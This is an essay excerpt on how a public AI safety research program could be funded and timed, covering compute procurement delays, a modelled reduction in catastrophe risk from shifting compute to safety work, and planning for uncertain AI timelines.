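Even computing power takes time to get. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. If a public program faced the same wait and placed its first order at the start of Gan's 18 months, its chips would arrive between month 12 and month 18.

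Early work is also worth more in Gan's model, because each discovery makes every later system safer. He starts with companies using 5% of their computing power for safety, then adds more, mostly early on, by taking it from customers. The extra safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the risk assumed for the original course. Gan presents these figures as results of assumed risks, not as forecasts. They also depend on redirecting computing power that companies already have, which is faster than building up a public program but requires the companies' consent or a law.

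A government could save time by spending heavily at the start, reserving computing power before hiring was finished, and using short contracts like those of the Office of Scientific Research and Development. It could also spend some of the early money on tools for slowing AI development, such as ways to verify what data centers are doing. If those tools worked and governments used them, safety research that takes longer would have more time to succeed.

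The 18-month scenario may also be wrong. If progress takes ten years, a program that starts now has time to train researchers and make mistakes. Since nobody knows how long progress will take, the program should include some work that could help within a year, such as improving security at existing data centers, and some that would take five years. A budget that reached Apollo's size only in its fourth year might do less good than a DARPA-sized budget that started immediately.
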